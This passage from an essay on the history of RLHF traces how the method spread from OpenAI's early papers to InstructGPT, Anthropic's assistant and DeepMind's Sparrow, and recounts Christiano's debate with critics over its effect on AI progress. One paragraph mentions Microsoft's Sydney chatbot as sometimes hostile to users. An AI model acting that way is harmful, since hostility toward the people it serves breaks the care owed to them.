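The other three teams cite the 2020 paper in similar ways. Nakano and colleagues follow it in optimizing answer quality directly, in how they interpret the reward and in using PPO. Ouyang and colleagues credit both papers for their overall method, and the 2020 paper for PPO and for working closely with labelers. Glaese and colleagues cite it for the cycle of collecting judgments and retraining, and as one of several sources for turning scores into predicted preferences. But for reinforcement learning they compare Sparrow with Anthropic's assistant, so DeepMind also had more recent work to learn from.

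At these steps, only Ouyang and colleagues also name the 2019 paper. It seems to have influenced the other teams' methods largely through the 2020 paper, since Stiennon and colleagues describe their approach there as similar to the 2019 one, adapted to batches.

Citations show which work a team knew and wanted to credit, but a team may cite a paper for an idea it already had. Glaese and colleagues often write "similar to," which is a weaker claim than "following."

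### Shared data and code

Anthropic's researchers trained and tested reward models on OpenAI's 2020 summary comparisons. They used this data mainly for side experiments, and Anthropic could have built its assistant without it. Bai and colleagues write that their work benefited from such public datasets. They hoped that releasing this kind of data would become standard practice, and they published their own helpfulness comparisons.

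The code is a weaker link between the two papers and the later assistants. Ziegler and colleagues released training code only for a 124-million-parameter model, and only for the simpler case in which labelers make all the comparisons before training. The 2020 release included code to run the 1.3-billion-parameter models, which is much less useful to a competitor than code to train them. A laboratory that wanted to train a model with 50 billion parameters or more still had to do most of the engineering itself.

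### People who worked on several of the systems

Jeffrey Wu is an author of all four OpenAI papers, and Paul Christiano is an author of three. The WebGPT team thanks Christiano and Beth Barnes for suggesting that project. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown are authors of the 2019 paper and the one on Anthropic's assistant, and Geoffrey Irving is an author of the 2019 paper and the one on Sparrow. Amodei also worked on the 2020 paper, and the WebGPT team credits him with suggesting work on factual errors in language models.

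These people changed laboratories late enough to take experience with them. Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and started a larger team in 2018 to fine-tune language models, according to Christiano's *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). After the 2019 paper, Irving left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team and led the work on the 2020 paper. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike succeeded him.

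Amodei was still an OpenAI author in September 2020, but by December 2021 he and Brown had co-written Anthropic's first paper on a general assistant. Before the language papers, in 2017, Amodei was Christiano's manager and persuaded him to use real human feedback in the first experiments instead of simulating it with a program. Amanda Askell worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, where she helped build its assistant.

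Researchers also read drafts from other laboratories. Daniel Ziegler and Jared Kaplan, the last author on Anthropic's paper, commented on the WebGPT draft. Deep Ganguli, another Anthropic author, commented on the Sparrow draft.

So each later team included someone who had worked on the original research and knew which attempts had failed. This knowledge can save months, especially for a method that depends heavily on how researchers train their labelers. But author lists don't show what these people taught their new colleagues.

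### Other sources of the method

OpenAI and DeepMind had both worked on learned rewards before 2019, since the 2017 experiments with games and robots were a joint project. In 2018, Leike and others at DeepMind proposed reward modeling as a general approach to alignment, in which a system learns from feedback what its user wants and then optimizes for it. Ouyang and colleagues took InstructGPT's stated aim, to act in accordance with the user's intention, from that proposal. By then Leike had moved to OpenAI, where he was one of InstructGPT's two team leads.

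Parts of the recipe are older still. Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward model to research on learning to rank, which search engines use to order results. Some ranking models are trained on people's explicit judgments and others on which links people click. Other researchers had already used human feedback as a reward in translation, dialogue and review writing. The KL penalty came from Jaques and colleagues' work on melodies and chatbots.

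The clearest case of parallel invention is a 2019 paper by Böhm and colleagues. They learned a reward function from human ratings of 2,500 summaries of news articles, then used reinforcement learning to train a summarizer on that reward. People preferred its summaries to those of a model trained to maximize ROUGE. Ziegler and colleagues call this concurrent work and credit it with studying the learned reward on news articles in more detail.

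Böhm and colleagues used ratings instead of choices and studied a single task, while OpenAI fine-tuned large pretrained language models as both policy and reward model and tried several tasks. This difference in scale mattered for the later assistants, which needed a policy that could already write well about almost anything. But Böhm's group combined a learned reward with reinforcement learning on text at almost the same time as OpenAI, so that central idea can't have been very hard to arrive at.

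Sparrow descends from the OpenAI papers, but it also drew on work from DeepMind and Anthropic. Glaese and colleagues adapted the use of supporting evidence from GopherCite, DeepMind's earlier question-answering system, along with its extra training signal for whether an answer is plausible and supported. They took the goal of a helpful and harmless assistant from Anthropic, but replaced "honest" with "correct" because their methods did not address honesty directly.

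### LaMDA and the route without reinforcement learning

Google's LaMDA, a dialogue model published in 2022, had goals much like those of the later assistants. Its developers wanted its conversation to be interesting, helpful, safe and grounded in facts, and they let the model consult outside information. But they had people give absolute ratings instead of comparing responses, and they trained the model with supervised learning. They used the same ratings to train classifiers that helped choose among candidate responses.

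Sparrow's most distinctive feature, its use of judgments on individual rules, also has its closest precedent in LaMDA, whose developers collected such judgments on safety rules before DeepMind did. Glaese and colleagues acknowledge that their rules resemble LaMDA's safety objectives, but point out that LaMDA, unlike Sparrow, did not use the separate labels for each rule to reduce or measure violations.

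LaMDA shows that a leading laboratory could build a capable assistant without the OpenAI recipe, even when both papers were public. Meta's BlenderBot 3 also did without reinforcement learning. Neither system shows that this method works as well as OpenAI's, because nobody trained the same base model both ways with equally good data. LaMDA's method also has much in common with RLHF. Both depend on paid human judgments, and choosing a response with a learned classifier is close to best-of-n sampling with a reward model.

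### Three explanations for the resemblance

The simplest explanation is that other laboratories copied a published method, and the citations support this, particularly at Anthropic, where researchers followed the 2020 paper even in a choice they couldn't justify. But copying alone doesn't explain why every later team included people who had co-written the 2019 paper. It also explains Sparrow less well, since DeepMind changed the optimizer, the loss and the reference model, and drew heavily on its own earlier work.

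Another possibility, and the one that fits the evidence best, is that a single research community developed the method and spread across three laboratories. This explains the shared authors, the exchange of drafts, and the influence OpenAI and DeepMind had on each other. People with experience of the method would also be more willing to replace parts of it, as all four later teams did. The citations fit too, since researchers normally cite work by former colleagues.

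Any capable laboratory might soon have found the method. The best evidence for this is the work of Böhm and colleagues, together with the many earlier uses of human feedback. According to Christiano, he and Alec Radford, another OpenAI researcher, built a prototype of preference training for language models in mid-2017, but the results were not promising enough to scale up. The prototype used a kind of network that predated the transformer, the design behind GPT-2. Weak language models may therefore have been the main obstacle, in which case better ones would have made the method attractive to many laboratories at once.

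However, none of the later assistants can be used to confirm this, because all had links to the original team. LaMDA is some evidence against it, because Google had strong language models and plenty of experience with reinforcement learning, yet LaMDA's developers chose a different method.

### The argument over Christiano's work

Researchers have also argued about whether the work on RLHF sped up AI development in general. Some people concerned with AI safety believe it did harm by making language models more useful and profitable, and so bringing dangerous capabilities closer. In his essay, Christiano defends his part in the work.

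He argues that most researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in the problems that would remain if it worked, such as how to judge actions whose consequences people can't evaluate. A working basic version would make those problems concrete, and proposed solutions, such as debate between models, use many of the same components.

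On the harm, Christiano argues that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line" at the time. He says that imitating good examples worked nearly as well and that other developers would have adopted RLHF once it became valuable. His "wild" guess is that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI a few days closer.

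In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one reader objected that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The reader estimated that ChatGPT had drawn about $10 billion of additional investment into AI, and credited RLHF with most of its success. Christiano replied that ChatGPT also had a better underlying model, was trained for conversation and was far easier for the public to use. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

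Customers used text-davinci-002, which had no PPO training, and this gives some support to Christiano's view. But that model did not become a sensation like ChatGPT, and too much else changed between the two to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

The commenters also disagreed about Sydney, the sometimes hostile chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023. The critic relied on an outside guess that Microsoft had used only supervised training, and took Sydney's behavior as a sign that a chatbot without RLHF was not commercially viable. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, because it repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and LaMDA did not, though neither of those used RLHF. Sydney is weak evidence for either side because the claim about its training was a guess.

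The two main participants came closer to agreeing on the size of the effect. Christiano accepted the $10 billion figure once he understood that the critic was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year. He estimated that human-level AI would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released, while the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Both are rough guesses about the effect of the whole release, of which RLHF was only one part.

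Christiano and the critic remained divided over whether others would have developed RLHF. Christiano pointed to John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team, he believed, had built ChatGPT. The critic was not convinced, because Schulman also worked at OpenAI and shared some of Christiano's concerns about safety. A laboratory with no connection to Christiano would have been better evidence. Anthropic does not meet that standard, and Sparrow barely does, because Irving had led the original language team with Christiano.

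Another commenter argued that the work was neutral if others would have done it anyway, and harmful if not. The reply was that doing something sooner or differently matters even if someone else would eventually have done it, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This seems right, so it is more useful to ask how much earlier RLHF arrived because of the work than whether it was inevitable.

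Christiano also raised an argument against his own impact. Most of the follow-up research he had hoped for didn't work well with models like GPT-3 and began to succeed only with stronger ones, so, he argued, safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else.

### Whether secrecy would have delayed anyone

This argument is about whether OpenAI should have done the research at all. Keeping the results secret would have been a smaller step, and its effect would have depended on how the method spread.

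If other laboratories copied the papers, secrecy would have delayed them while they rediscovered details such as the closer training of labelers and the separate value network. They would still have had the basic method from the 2017 paper.

If the method spread mainly through people, secrecy would have done little to slow Anthropic or DeepMind. Confidentiality agreements might have stopped Amodei, Brown and Irving from sharing specific results, but they would still have known that the approach was promising. Researchers without such colleagues would have lost much more. Hugging Face's team, for example, relied on OpenAI's published code and data to reproduce the results. Secrecy could have limited the method to a few companies for longer without preventing any of them from building an assistant.

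Keeping the method secret would have gained little time if any strong laboratory would soon have found it. Some developers might also have chosen a different method, such as LaMDA's ratings and supervised training. Christiano similarly wrote that RLHF would most likely have gone unused only if cruder alternatives worked just as well.

For the laboratories in this history, a delay of months seems more likely than one of years, given the public work of 2017 and the parallel result of 2019. This judgment rests on four assistants, all built by teams with ties to the first paper. Later adopters such as DeepSeek, which used learned reward models for general requests in 2025, can't settle the question, because ChatGPT had already shown every laboratory that the method could produce a popular product.
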